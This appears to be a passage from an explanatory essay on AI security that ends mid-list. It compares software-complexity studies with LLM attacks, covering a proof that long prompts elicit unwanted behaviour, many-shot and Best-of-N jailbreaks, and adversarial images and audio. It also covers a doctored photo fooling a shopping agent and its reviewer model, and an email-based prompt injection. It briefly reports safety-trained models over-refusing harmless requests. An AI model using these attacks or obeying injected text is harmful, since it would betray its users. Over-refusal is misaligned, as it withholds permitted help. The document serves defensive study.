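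When LibreSSL and BoringSSL split from OpenSSL, OpenSSL contained 59 vulnerabilities that were reported only after both new libraries were released. Fifteen of these (25%) were gone from LibreSSL and 24 (41%) from BoringSSL. The teams could not have looked up these flaws when choosing what to delete, so the deletions very probably removed them.

The larger cut removed a smaller share of the flaws than of the code. The 30% of the code that BoringSSL kept contained 59% of the flaws, more than three times as many per line as the code it discarded. People may search heavily used code more thoroughly, or the essential parts of an encryption library may be harder to write. Either way, a team that removes unneeded features may still have most of the risk in the features it keeps.

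The comparison also leaves out any new flaws that the two teams introduced. Google's developers rewrote parts of the code they kept, so deletion may not explain every difference. By 2020, LibreSSL had grown back to roughly the size OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed was disclosed.

Blessing and colleagues also compared cryptographic code with other software. OpenSSL had 1.19 vulnerabilities per thousand new lines, against 0.40 for the Ubuntu operating system and 0.29 for Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic. Mozilla's cryptographic library had 0.45, much closer to Ubuntu than to OpenSSL. The rate of one flaw per thousand lines therefore describes OpenSSL and should not be applied to software in general.

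### Connections between programs and within organisations

Most programs rely on packages of code that other people maintain. *Dependency Network Structure and Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chains* (Yoo, Craighead and Samtani, 2025) studied 40,049 packages and found that those with more dependencies were more likely to rely on a vulnerable one. Some link is almost inevitable, since each added dependency may contain a flaw. More informatively, the depth of a package's dependencies mattered more than their breadth. A package that relies on another, which relies on a third, exposes its users to code that its developers may never have examined.

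Organisations can be complex in a similar way. In *Complexity and Security* (2013), Schneier cited a survey in which more than half the respondents from medium-sized and large organisations blamed complex policies for a security breach, a system outage or both. He cautioned that the survey had only 127 respondents, that they chose to reply, and that nobody could verify their answers.

Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im (2025) had better data, covering 445 US hospital groups from 2009 to 2017. They distinguished *complicatedness*, which comes from many parts connected in a structured way, from *complexity*, which comes from improvised and unpredictable interactions. Groups with more complicated medical services, technology and management had more breaches, and improvised interactions strengthened this effect.

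*Complexity*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes hospitals with incompatible systems that exchanged patient data ad hoc. A central data warehouse standardised those exchanges and reduced breaches, although it added components and dependencies. Judging vulnerability by the number of components would give the wrong answer here, as it would for the Windows XP firewall.

The hospital study is observational, so groups that adopted a shared platform may also have had better security staff. It also measured breaches rather than software flaws, and breaches depend on whether anyone attacks and whether the hospital notices.

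Schneier and Vance (2025) discuss this study and one by Liang and colleagues (2025) in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, and recommend more research on complexity and security in organisations. The essay's keywords include mergers and acquisitions, which is probably the setting that Liang and colleagues studied. Schneier is commenting on research that applies his own principle, so the essay helps explain the argument but isn't an independent test of it.

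### What carries over to AI

An email assistant contains a lot of ordinary software. Its components unpack attachments, decode images, open web pages, store notes and check whether the model may send a message. A flaw in the image decoder could let an attacker run a program on the company's server before the model reads anything. The software studies apply directly to this code. If the company adds a calendar tool, it adds an interface and probably several packages, any of which could have a conventional software vulnerability.

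The hospital study suggests, by analogy, that the arrangement of an assistant's tools matters as well as their number. If every tool can pass text to every other tool, there are many routes to check. Adding one component through which all such text must pass might make the system easier to analyse, but nobody can estimate the size of that benefit from hospital data.

The model itself differs from conventional software because its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program that runs the model applies much the same sequence of calculations to every input, and a developer can replace the weights without changing a line of that program. The program's length and cyclomatic complexity would then be the same whether the model obeyed every hostile email or none.

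The OpenSSL rate of one vulnerability per thousand lines of code can't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities a model with a hundred billion weights has. A longer program gives programmers more chances to make mistakes, but nobody writes the weights by hand, and a model with more of them may be better at recognising an attack.

Conventional software and AI models are also repaired differently. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a missing check, which closed that flaw for everyone who installed the update. If a model follows instructions hidden in an email, its developer has no faulty line of code to correct, but can train the model to follow such instructions less often. Only tests of the model's behaviour can measure how much that training helped.

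## Longer prompts and the proof that they can elicit unwanted behaviour

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. The best-known one, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), shows that if a model meets certain conditions, some prompt will bring out behaviour that safety training has made rare but not removed. The behaviour becomes more likely as the prompt gets longer. If real models meet those conditions, training alone cannot secure any input channel that carries enough text, which would support premise 2.

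### A model as a mixture of two components

The method, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, first scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The model's score is the average (the "expectation" in the name) over the sentences it might produce next.

A language model learns from many sources, some polite and some abusive, so Wolf and colleagues treat each text it produces as if it came from either an ill-behaved component or a well-behaved one. The weight of the ill-behaved component, *a*, is its share of the model's output before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training is meant to make *a* tiny.

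A prompt changes the weights. If the ill-behaved component is twice as likely as the well-behaved one to produce a certain sentence, a prompt containing that sentence doubles the odds that the ill-behaved component supplies the continuation. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on new evidence:

Odds after the prompt = *a*/(1 − *a*) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Here P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved components give to the prompt. A second quantity, *b*, measures how easy the components are to tell apart. Each additional sentence from the ill-behaved component raises the logarithm of the odds by at least *b* on average. If *b* is 0.5, a typical sentence of this kind multiplies the odds by at least e^0.5, or about 1.65.

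Suppose *a* is one in a million and *b* is 0.5. The attacker adds hostile sentences one at a time:

| Hostile sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 37 | 99% |

The attacker needs log(1/*a*)/*b* sentences to reach even odds, which is 13.8/0.5, or about 28. Because this number grows with the logarithm of 1/*a*, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences if the developer halves *a* through further training, and only 14 more if the ill-behaved component becomes a thousand times rarer.

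### The exact theorem

The main theorem concerns the model's score after the prompt. Let γ be a negative number that the ill-behaved component's score never exceeds, and let ε be a small margin. Then a prompt exists that brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/*b*) × (log(1/*a*) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

A weight of 99% on the ill-behaved component corresponds to a margin of 0.02, because two scores can differ by at most 2 and so the remaining 1% can shift the score by at most 0.02. The theorem then gives 39 sentences for the example above, slightly more than the 37 in the table.

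The theorem has three conditions:

- The model's output is a mixture of the two components, and *a* is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved component keeps a score of γ or lower after every possible prompt.
- The next sentence still separates the components by more than *b* on average, however much text the ill-behaved component has already produced.

The proof also assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that nobody adjusts its internal activations while it runs. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so a long set of instructions would need a version of the theorem that scores whole passages.

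Conversations make the attack harder. If a user asks for a racist remark and the model refuses, the refusal becomes part of the text that the model reads next. It is typical of the well-behaved component, so it shifts the odds back. For conversations, Wolf and colleagues also assume that the ill-behaved component is always the likelier source of a bad sentence, and they limit how far each reply can shift the odds. The attacker must then write extra sentences to outweigh each reply:

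(*b*′/*b*) × *r* + (σ/*b*) × √(*nr*/δ) + 1

In this formula, *r* is the length of the reply, *n* is the number of replies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *b*′ is the most that a well-behaved sentence shifts the odds on average, and σ measures how much the shifts vary. Wolf and colleagues estimated *b*′/*b* at 1.5 and σ/*b* at 0.35 for one pair of models. With those ratios, five replies of four sentences each, and δ at 10%, the attacker needs about 12 extra sentences per reply, which raises the total from 39 sentences to about 98.

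The paper covers two other defences. A developer can put a fixed instruction to behave well at the start of every prompt, and the extra text an attacker needs then grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. With the same ratios, the attacker needs about 20 more sentences to overcome a ten-sentence instruction. A developer can also generate several answers and send only the best one, but this helps less because a long enough prompt makes all the answers bad. Choosing the best of 100 answers adds log(100)/0.5, or about nine sentences, to the prompt the attacker needs.

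### Measurements on Llama 2

Nobody can extract an ill-behaved component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, that they had trained on statements expressing a disagreeable personality. They sampled text from the copy and gave it to the original model as a prompt. After about three sentences, the original began to produce similar statements. Meta's default instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

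Across the behaviours they tested, log(1/*a*) was between 18 and 30 and *b* between 5 and 20. Dividing the first by the second gives prompts of one to six sentences, so the example's 28 sentences are more than an attacker would need at these values. However, the experiments tested opinions and personality traits, and a model that readily turns disagreeable might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The researchers also trained the copy to differ from the original, which may have made *b* larger than it would be between two components of one model.

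Safety training might partly defeat itself. The estimate of *b* was five times smaller for a version of the model without safety training, so training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. Suppose training lowers *a* from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. This makes log(1/*a*) four times as large, which alone would make the attacker's prompt four times as long. But if *b* also rises fivefold, the prompt ends up 20% shorter than before training. Wolf and colleagues present this only as a conjecture.

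### Whether real models meet the conditions

The paper's abstract claims the result for any behaviour that has a finite probability, meaning a probability above zero. That condition alone would exclude almost nothing, because a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) similarly argues that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with a probability above zero.

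The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability of bad behaviour. Imagine a model that produces a bad sentence one time in a hundred, whatever text came before. No prompt can make this model more likely to behave badly. The theorem does not apply because the model contains no ill-behaved component with a fixed weight. Such a component would have to account for the same share *a* of the model's texts at every length. But the chance that every sentence is bad is 1 in 10²⁰ for ten sentences and keeps shrinking as the text grows, so *a* cannot be above zero.

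The theorem therefore applies only if bad text makes further bad text more likely and this effect lasts. Language models usually continue in the style of what they have read, so the assumption is reasonable. But a developer could train a model to break off after a hostile passage, and if the training worked at every length, the model would not meet the theorem's conditions.

Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of the result in which the components become harder to tell apart as the prompt grows. The attack still works if the difference shrinks slowly, for example in inverse proportion to the square root of the prompt's length, but it takes much more text. In the example, the prompt length that guarantees even odds rises from 28 sentences to about 760. If the difference halved with every sentence, all the typical hostile sentences together would multiply the odds by less than three, and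 the guarantee would fail.

The mixture is therefore a useful model of one way an attack can work, but nobody has shown that a deployed system meets its conditions at every prompt length.

### Whether an attacker can find the prompt

A prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it. Wolf and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that most long texts from the ill-behaved component will work. In the example, doubling the length to 77 sentences gives a random sample of such text at least a 90% chance of working. The attacker still needs a source of that text. In the Llama 2 experiment, the researchers had the model's weights and could train a disagreeable copy, which an outsider cannot do with a closed model. An attacker might train an open model instead, but the theorem does not guarantee that its text would work.

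Related research on prompt control studies which outputs a model can be made to produce with prompts of a given length. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, call these outputs the *reachable set*. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. They succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually followed the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one.

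These results weaken the idea that rare outputs are safe. But they concern a single token, and a harmful answer needs hundreds in a sensible order. The models were Falcon 7B, Llama 7B and Falcon 40B, all small or old by current standards. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can do, deriving a condition that an output of one attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) must meet to be reachable. They did not extend this result to a whole model.

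*Taming AI Bots* adds that the reachable set shrinks if the attacker has limited time, such as one working day. An attacker with a day may therefore be able to elicit much less from a model than one who can keep trying indefinitely, even if the same prompts are available to both.

### Filters outside the model

The theorem does not cover a separate program that reads the prompt or the answer and can block it. The nearest case is a system that picks the best of several answers, but that system must send one of them, while a filter can send nothing.

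*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts or answers can face severe computational barriers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes how such proofs work. A harmful prompt can look the same as a harmless one to any fast filter, while a more powerful model with access to a hidden key can tell them apart. This is an extreme form of the Base64 problem, because no practical filter could learn to decode the message.

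Such a proof concerns the worst case. Most attackers do not use cryptography to build their prompts, so a filter could still stop most attacks in practice. But the result means that a developer cannot prove a powerful model safe just by adding a filter that uses little compute.

Dutt and colleagues also tested filters on current models. Several of the filters examined multiple candidate answers and tried to pick a harmless one. Examining more candidates reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and filter. The evidence is weak because they used keywords to decide what was harmful. A keyword test can count a refusal as harmful because it names a crime, and can miss dangerous advice given in neutral words.

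They correctly argue that safety training makes some harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible. But the size of the remaining probability matters more than whether it is zero. A system that fails once in 10²⁰ answers would be safe enough for almost any purpose.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) described an attack that resembled the theorem in practice. They wrote long fictional dialogues in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, added the real question at the end, and sent the whole text as a single prompt. The model tended to continue the pattern and answer.

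This avoids the difficulty with conversations because the attacker writes the assistant's lines, so the text contains no real refusals to shift the odds back. The attacker also doesn't need access to an ill-behaved component, because freely available models without safety training can write the examples.

Claude 2.0 resisted prompts with five examples but consistently gave harmful answers with 256. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for every model in the study, including GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. For requests such as those for violent or deceptive content, Anil and colleagues tried prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, and the attack's success rate was still rising at that length. Prompts this long were possible only because context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023.

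The attack's success followed a power law in the number of examples *n*:

Average of −log(probability of the harmful answer) = *C* × *n*^(−*r*) + *K*

A lower value means a more successful attack. *C* sets the starting point, *r* is how fast the model learns from the examples, and *K* is the lowest value the attack can reach. The following table uses invented values, with *r* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. The last column shows a model with more safety training, which doubles *C* from 10 to 20.

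| Examples in the prompt | Typical probability, *C* = 10 | Typical probability, *C* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% |

With one example, the extra training makes the harmful answer about 20,000 times less likely. But an attacker who can use four times as many examples can cancel that reduction. A test with short prompts would show a huge improvement, even though the attack still works in a long context.

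Anil and colleagues observed this pattern in real training. Ordinary safety training changed the starting point but did not slow the learning. Training the model specifically to refuse many-shot prompts also did not stop the attack when the prompts were long enough. Modifying the prompt worked better, and Rylan Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, reports that in one case it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

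Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so attackers needed fewer of them. This may be because the attack relies on the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which developers want. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of its research, reports that learning harmless tasks this way, such as answering quiz questions, follows the same kind of power law as the attack. If both kinds of learning depend on the same mechanism, a developer who weakens it to stop the attack could make the model less useful.

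Attackers also had some freedom in how they wrote the examples. Replacing the labels for user and assistant with "Question" and "Answer" did not slow the learning. The examples could cover different topics from the final question, provided they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone did not produce deceptive content, but a mixture of other harmful topics did. An attacker therefore does not need samples of dangerous information to obtain it.

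A long message to the email assistant could therefore contain the whole attack. It is less certain that the attack would work, because Anil and colleagues tested prompts in which the attacker was the user. The basic attack also needed direct access to the model through a programming interface, since chat applications did not let users insert invented replies.

The results are consistent with the theorem that more hostile text makes bad behaviour more likely, but they do not confirm the two-component mixture model. In that model, −log(probability) falls in a nearly straight line as the prompt grows and then quickly approaches zero, whereas under a power law it falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Real models may combine many kinds of learning that the mixture leaves out.

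Later tests gave mixed results. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *PANDAS* (2025) improved the attack and tested it on open models of about that size, but did not find that more examples consistently helped. The improved attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B still exceeded 60% with 64 examples. Small models may lose track of long prompts, or their developers may have trained them against attacks with a particular number of examples.

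### Newer models and long contexts

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied long prompts that contain no examples of bad behaviour. They split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole request. They scattered the fragments through the text of a book and asked the model to describe the complete procedure. For comparison, they also hid each whole request in the book.

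The next table gives the percentage of answers that did not fulfil the harmful request. The fragment columns show averages across the three ways the researchers split the requests.

| Model | Whole request, no book | Whole, 16,000 tokens | Whole, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no book | Fragments, 16,000 tokens | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
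| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 99 | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| Average of all 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 | 55 | 43 | 42 |

Splitting the request lowered the average far more than adding text did. Splitting alone, without any book, lowered it from 100% to 55%. The first 16,000 tokens of text lowered it by another 12 points, but the next 48,000 lowered it by only one more. Some models did better at 64,000 tokens than at 16,000. In this test, more context did not steadily weaken models the way more examples did in many-shot jailbreaking.

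The mixture does not explain the effect of the book either, because ordinary fiction should be about equally likely under both components and so leave the odds almost unchanged. A simpler explanation is that models sometimes assemble the request without detecting that it is harmful. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b harmless requests split up in the same way, and at 64,000 tokens it reconstructed at least 95% of them. When the requests were harmful, only 40% to 53% of its answers at that length were safe.

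More reasoning before the answer made safe answers more common. At 64,000 tokens, the larger GPT-oss-120b answered safely 12% of the time with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. This may be because reasoning helps a model recognise harmful requests. At 16,000 tokens, the smaller model failed to recognise the assembled request as harmful in 73% of cases at low effort, against 13% at high effort. These results give some support to the view that a capable model can defend itself better, although the extra reasoning takes time and costs money.

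The test counts any answer that does not completely fulfil the request as safe, including confused or partial ones. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and the results may not hold for later models. The test also does not repeat the many-shot attack, so it cannot show whether the old power law still applies.

Very long prompts can also hinder the attacker. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents with long contexts and found that their performance had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. Refusal rates changed unpredictably. Some models refused much more often once enough text was added, so a longer prompt sometimes made an attack less likely to succeed.

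Developers can also train models to be more cautious, but this can make them refuse more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with two versions that had extra safety training. The share of safe answers to split requests rose from 34% to 55% in one version and to 82% in the other. In a separate test, the original model refused 1.6% of harmless requests, while the safer versions refused 36% and 41%.

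## Images and audio as ways in

Image and audio input each give attackers another channel, and there are two reasons to expect these channels to be less secure than text. Attackers can search for an image that works as an attack more efficiently than for a sentence that does, and developers may have done most of their safety training on text. Experiments from 2023 support the first reason, but mainly for attackers who have the model's weights.

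### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A model that accepts images usually has an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers like those the language model uses for tokens. The path from pixels to answer is then one long calculation, so an attacker with the weights can work out, for every pixel at once, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make a chosen answer more likely. These directions form the *gradient*. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly in the directions that help, recalculates and repeats. To keep the picture looking normal, the attacker limits how much each pixel can change.

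Text does not allow such small steps. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but cannot make the word "invoice" 1% more like "password". The attacker can use the gradient to find candidate token swaps, but still has to test them.

Images also give an attacker more possible inputs than text does. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for MiniGPT-4, a small open model in which a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up as much room as 32 tokens. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ such pictures, but only 10¹²⁸ sequences of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Both numbers are far too large for trial and error, so having a gradient to follow matters more than the number of possible inputs.

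The second reason is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described for Base64. A model may be able to read a request in a picture but not have learned to refuse it in that form. The training that adds vision may also weaken existing safeguards. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) gave the open model LLaVA harmful requests along with an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower, and it complied with 4% of them. They suspected that the vision training had undone some of its safety training.

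### Experiments on open models in 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried to make chat models produce particular toxic words. Their best text attack, which could change up to 30 tokens, worked 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open model trained to avoid toxic output. Their image attack worked every time on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter.

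Part of this gap came from weak text attacks. Carlini and colleagues built test problems for GPT-2, an older model, and used brute force to make sure that each had a solution. The better of their two text attacks solved only 11% of the problems, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed where theirs had failed.

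Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, a stronger text attack. Bailey and colleagues compared it with image attacks on LLaVA. In the first image column below, each pixel could change by at most 6% of its range, a change people barely notice.

| Attacker's goal | Slightly altered image | Image with no limit on changes | Text (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a fixed sentence that promotes a website | 99% | 100% | 13.5% |
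| Write a command that emails the user's message to the attacker | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer harmful requests | 92% | 64% | 82% |

For jailbreaks, the text attack GCG came within ten points of the slightly altered image and beat the image altered without limit. The image's advantage was much larger when the attacker wanted exact control, as someone attacking an email assistant would. The scoring exaggerates the difference in the first row because an answer had to match the target sentence exactly, and most answers to the text attack contained that sentence followed by stray words.

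Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can use one image to elicit many kinds of harmful output. They optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions. The next table gives the share of answers that complied.

| Type of instruction | Ordinary image | Attack image | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
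| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The image made the model more likely to give instructions for crimes, although the 66 sentences contained none. The text attack was weaker in every category, even though it used about 12 times as much computation. However, MiniGPT-4 already complied with half the requests about violence and crime when given a harmless picture, so the attack had little protection to remove. Qi and colleagues also warned that better text searches might narrow the gap between the two attacks.

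Research on image classifiers, which only name what a picture shows, gives some idea of how fast defences improve. Bailey and colleagues cite a public ranking of classifiers under attack, in which the best one labelled 65.88% of slightly altered pictures correctly in October 2020 and 70.69% in August 2023. The failure rate fell by only about a seventh in almost three years, despite hundreds of papers on the problem. This fits premise 3, although progress on classifiers may be a poor guide to progress on language models.

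### Attackers without the weights

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their main models, so outsiders cannot calculate gradients for them. An outsider could instead optimise an image on an open model and try it on a closed one. If the image works on both, researchers say the attack *transfers*. GCG's text attacks transferred to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

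Image attacks transferred much less well between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested them on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on, whether or not it had safety training, but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models together jailbroke all eight and none outside the group.

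The researchers found that the attack transferred only between near-copies of a model. In one test, three target models had the same starting weights as the attacked model but received additional training data. The image raised their score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. The effect also faded as a single model was trained further. When the researchers optimised an image on eight near-copies, they could usually break another one almost completely.

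Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may transfer badly between models because an image can be varied in so many ways. An attacker can find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or even of eight at once, since breaking eight took about as many steps as breaking one. A short string of text has far fewer possible forms, so a string that works may be more likely to exploit a weakness that other models share. If so, the same freedom that helps an attacker who has a model's weights makes the resulting images less useful against models whose weights the attacker lacks.

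Other results are mostly consistent with this. Bailey and colleagues optimised an image on two models, but it never worked on a third. Qi and colleagues reported partial transfer. An image made for InstructBLIP raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.8% to 52.4% in MiniGPT-4, which uses the same language model, and from 9.2% to 20.6% in LLaVA. But they measured toxic language, which is easier to produce than a useful answer to a harmful request.

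The risk to the email assistant therefore depends on which model the company chose. If it uses an open model unchanged, a stranger can download the same weights, use them to prepare an attack image and email it. If it uses a closed model, the stranger needs a near-copy of the model or a method that works without gradients. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they do not claim that images that transfer between models are impossible.

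### The same requests in text, images and sound

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't use gradients. A program sends the same request many times with random changes until the model answers. The changes might be odd capital letters in text, different fonts and colours in a picture of the words, or a different pitch and background noise in a recording.

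The tests used the same 159 harmful requests in each form. A request counted as a success if any attempt produced relevant harmful information, so these rates are shares of requests, not attempts.

| Model | Text, up to 10,000 attempts | Image, up to 7,200 attempts | Audio, up to 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

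For audio, the researchers used a separate version of GPT-4o built for live speech. The different limits on attempts explain little of the gap. With 7,200 attempts each, text attacks succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and image attacks on 56%. Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model the researchers compared, but on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate for audio was about ten percentage points higher than for text.

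These pictures only spelled out the request, so the experiment tests whether safety training carries over from typed words to pictures of words, not whether the gradient attack works. It gives no sign that images were the weaker channel in these models. The rates may be lower partly because the models misread some of the distorted pictures, particularly GPT-4o, which received them at low resolution. The random changes also differ between text, images and sound, and it is unclear whether they are equally disruptive.

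All three models date from 2024, so the table cannot show whether the gaps are narrower or wider in current models. A fair test would give a current model the same requests in all three forms, with the same number of attempts for each.

The attack also shows how high per-input robustness can coexist with a high attack success rate. Asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests. After 100 varied attempts it had answered 41%. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts works is

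1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in a thousand, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of 7,200 almost always will. Real success rates rise more gradually with the number of attempts because some requests succeed within a few tries while others need thousands.

Hughes and colleagues described the rise with a power law like the one for many-shot jailbreaking, but with the number of attempts in place of the number of examples. From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. However, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) refitted the text results and found that Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate does not follow a clean power law.

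A limit on attempts would help, but it would have to be strict. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the successful text jailbreaks came within the first 100 attempts. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost the researchers $9 and jailbroke the model on half the requests.

Attackers can also combine methods. When Hughes and colleagues put an optimised introduction before each request, their success rate rose from 32% to 70% for images on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 59% to 87% for audio on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

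Image input can add risk even when it is a weaker channel for attacks than text. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot can use any of its channels, so image input helps them only with requests that fail as text. But someone trying to hijack another person's assistant may control only a picture on a web page, in which case they could not attack it without image input.

### A doctored product photo

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested this second kind of attack. Their agents carried out tasks on test versions of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The attacker was another user of the site, such as a seller, who could change one of their own pictures in ways too slight for people to notice. The picture filled less than 5% of the screen the agent saw. The attacker might try to make the agent add a certain product to the basket or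 report the wrong colour.

The attack reached its goal in up to 67% of the 200 tasks, a figure that comes from an agent based on GPT-4V. For the newer GPT-4o, the result depended on how the agent read pictures:

| What the attacker altered | How the agent read pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | From the screenshot | 40% |
| Product photo | An open model described them | 31% |
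| Product photo | GPT-4o described them first | 19% |
| Product photo | From the screenshot | 10% |

Developers add a model that describes images because it helps the agent complete more tasks. In this case, the added model made a closed system easier to attack. Its weights were public, so the attacker could use gradients against it instead of attacking GPT-4o's vision directly. The attacker's message appeared in 92% of the descriptions, and the agent carried it out in 31% of the tasks.

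In the last two rows, the attacker optimised the photo on openly available image encoders, so the results show some transfer to a closed model. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings, because their images had to make a model answer many kinds of harmful request. Misdirecting a shopping agent may only require changing what one photo seems to show.

Wu and colleagues also gave the GPT-4o agent more computation. In one version, a second model call acted as a reviewer, which checked the agent's work and could send it back with written criticism. Attack success fell from 31% to 25% when the reviewer received an honest description of the photo. It rose to 36% when the reviewer received the doctored description, because the reviewer approved more of the actions the attacker wanted and sometimes recommended them. Results were similar for a version that scored several possible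 actions before choosing one, with attack success at 26% with an honest description and 38% with a doctored one.

The increases are modest, about 10 and 14 tasks out of 200, but they support Schneier and Raghavan's warning that a second model creates a second target. A reviewer is most useful if it has a source of information that the attacker cannot alter.

Each test began on the page that contained the altered item, so all these rates apply only when the agent sees that item. A real seller would have to wait for an agent to visit, so the chance of success per listing would be lower.

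More encouragingly for defenders, the same kind of attack succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-4V but 31% of the time against GPT-4o, even though both models accepted images. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give untrusted content less authority than the user's instructions. They had chosen the wording of their text attacks to work well on GPT-4V, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement if they used the same wording in the images.

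## Tools, retrieved text and memory

The seller with the doctored photo could attack the shopping agent only because it had a browser. Tools that read email or web pages bring strangers' text into the same context as the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack as *indirect prompt injection* in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. They pointed out that an attacker could instead leave instructions where someone else's model would retrieve them, and they compared reading such text to running a stranger's code.

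### One email from arrival to action

The stranger's email asking the assistant to forward invoices to an outside address could succeed in six steps:

1. The mail server delivers the message. Nothing else happens, because the model has not read it.
2. The next morning the user asks for a summary of new mail. The program that runs the assistant gives the model its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the user's request.
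3. The model asks to use the inbox tool. The program fetches the new messages and adds their text to the same sequence of tokens.
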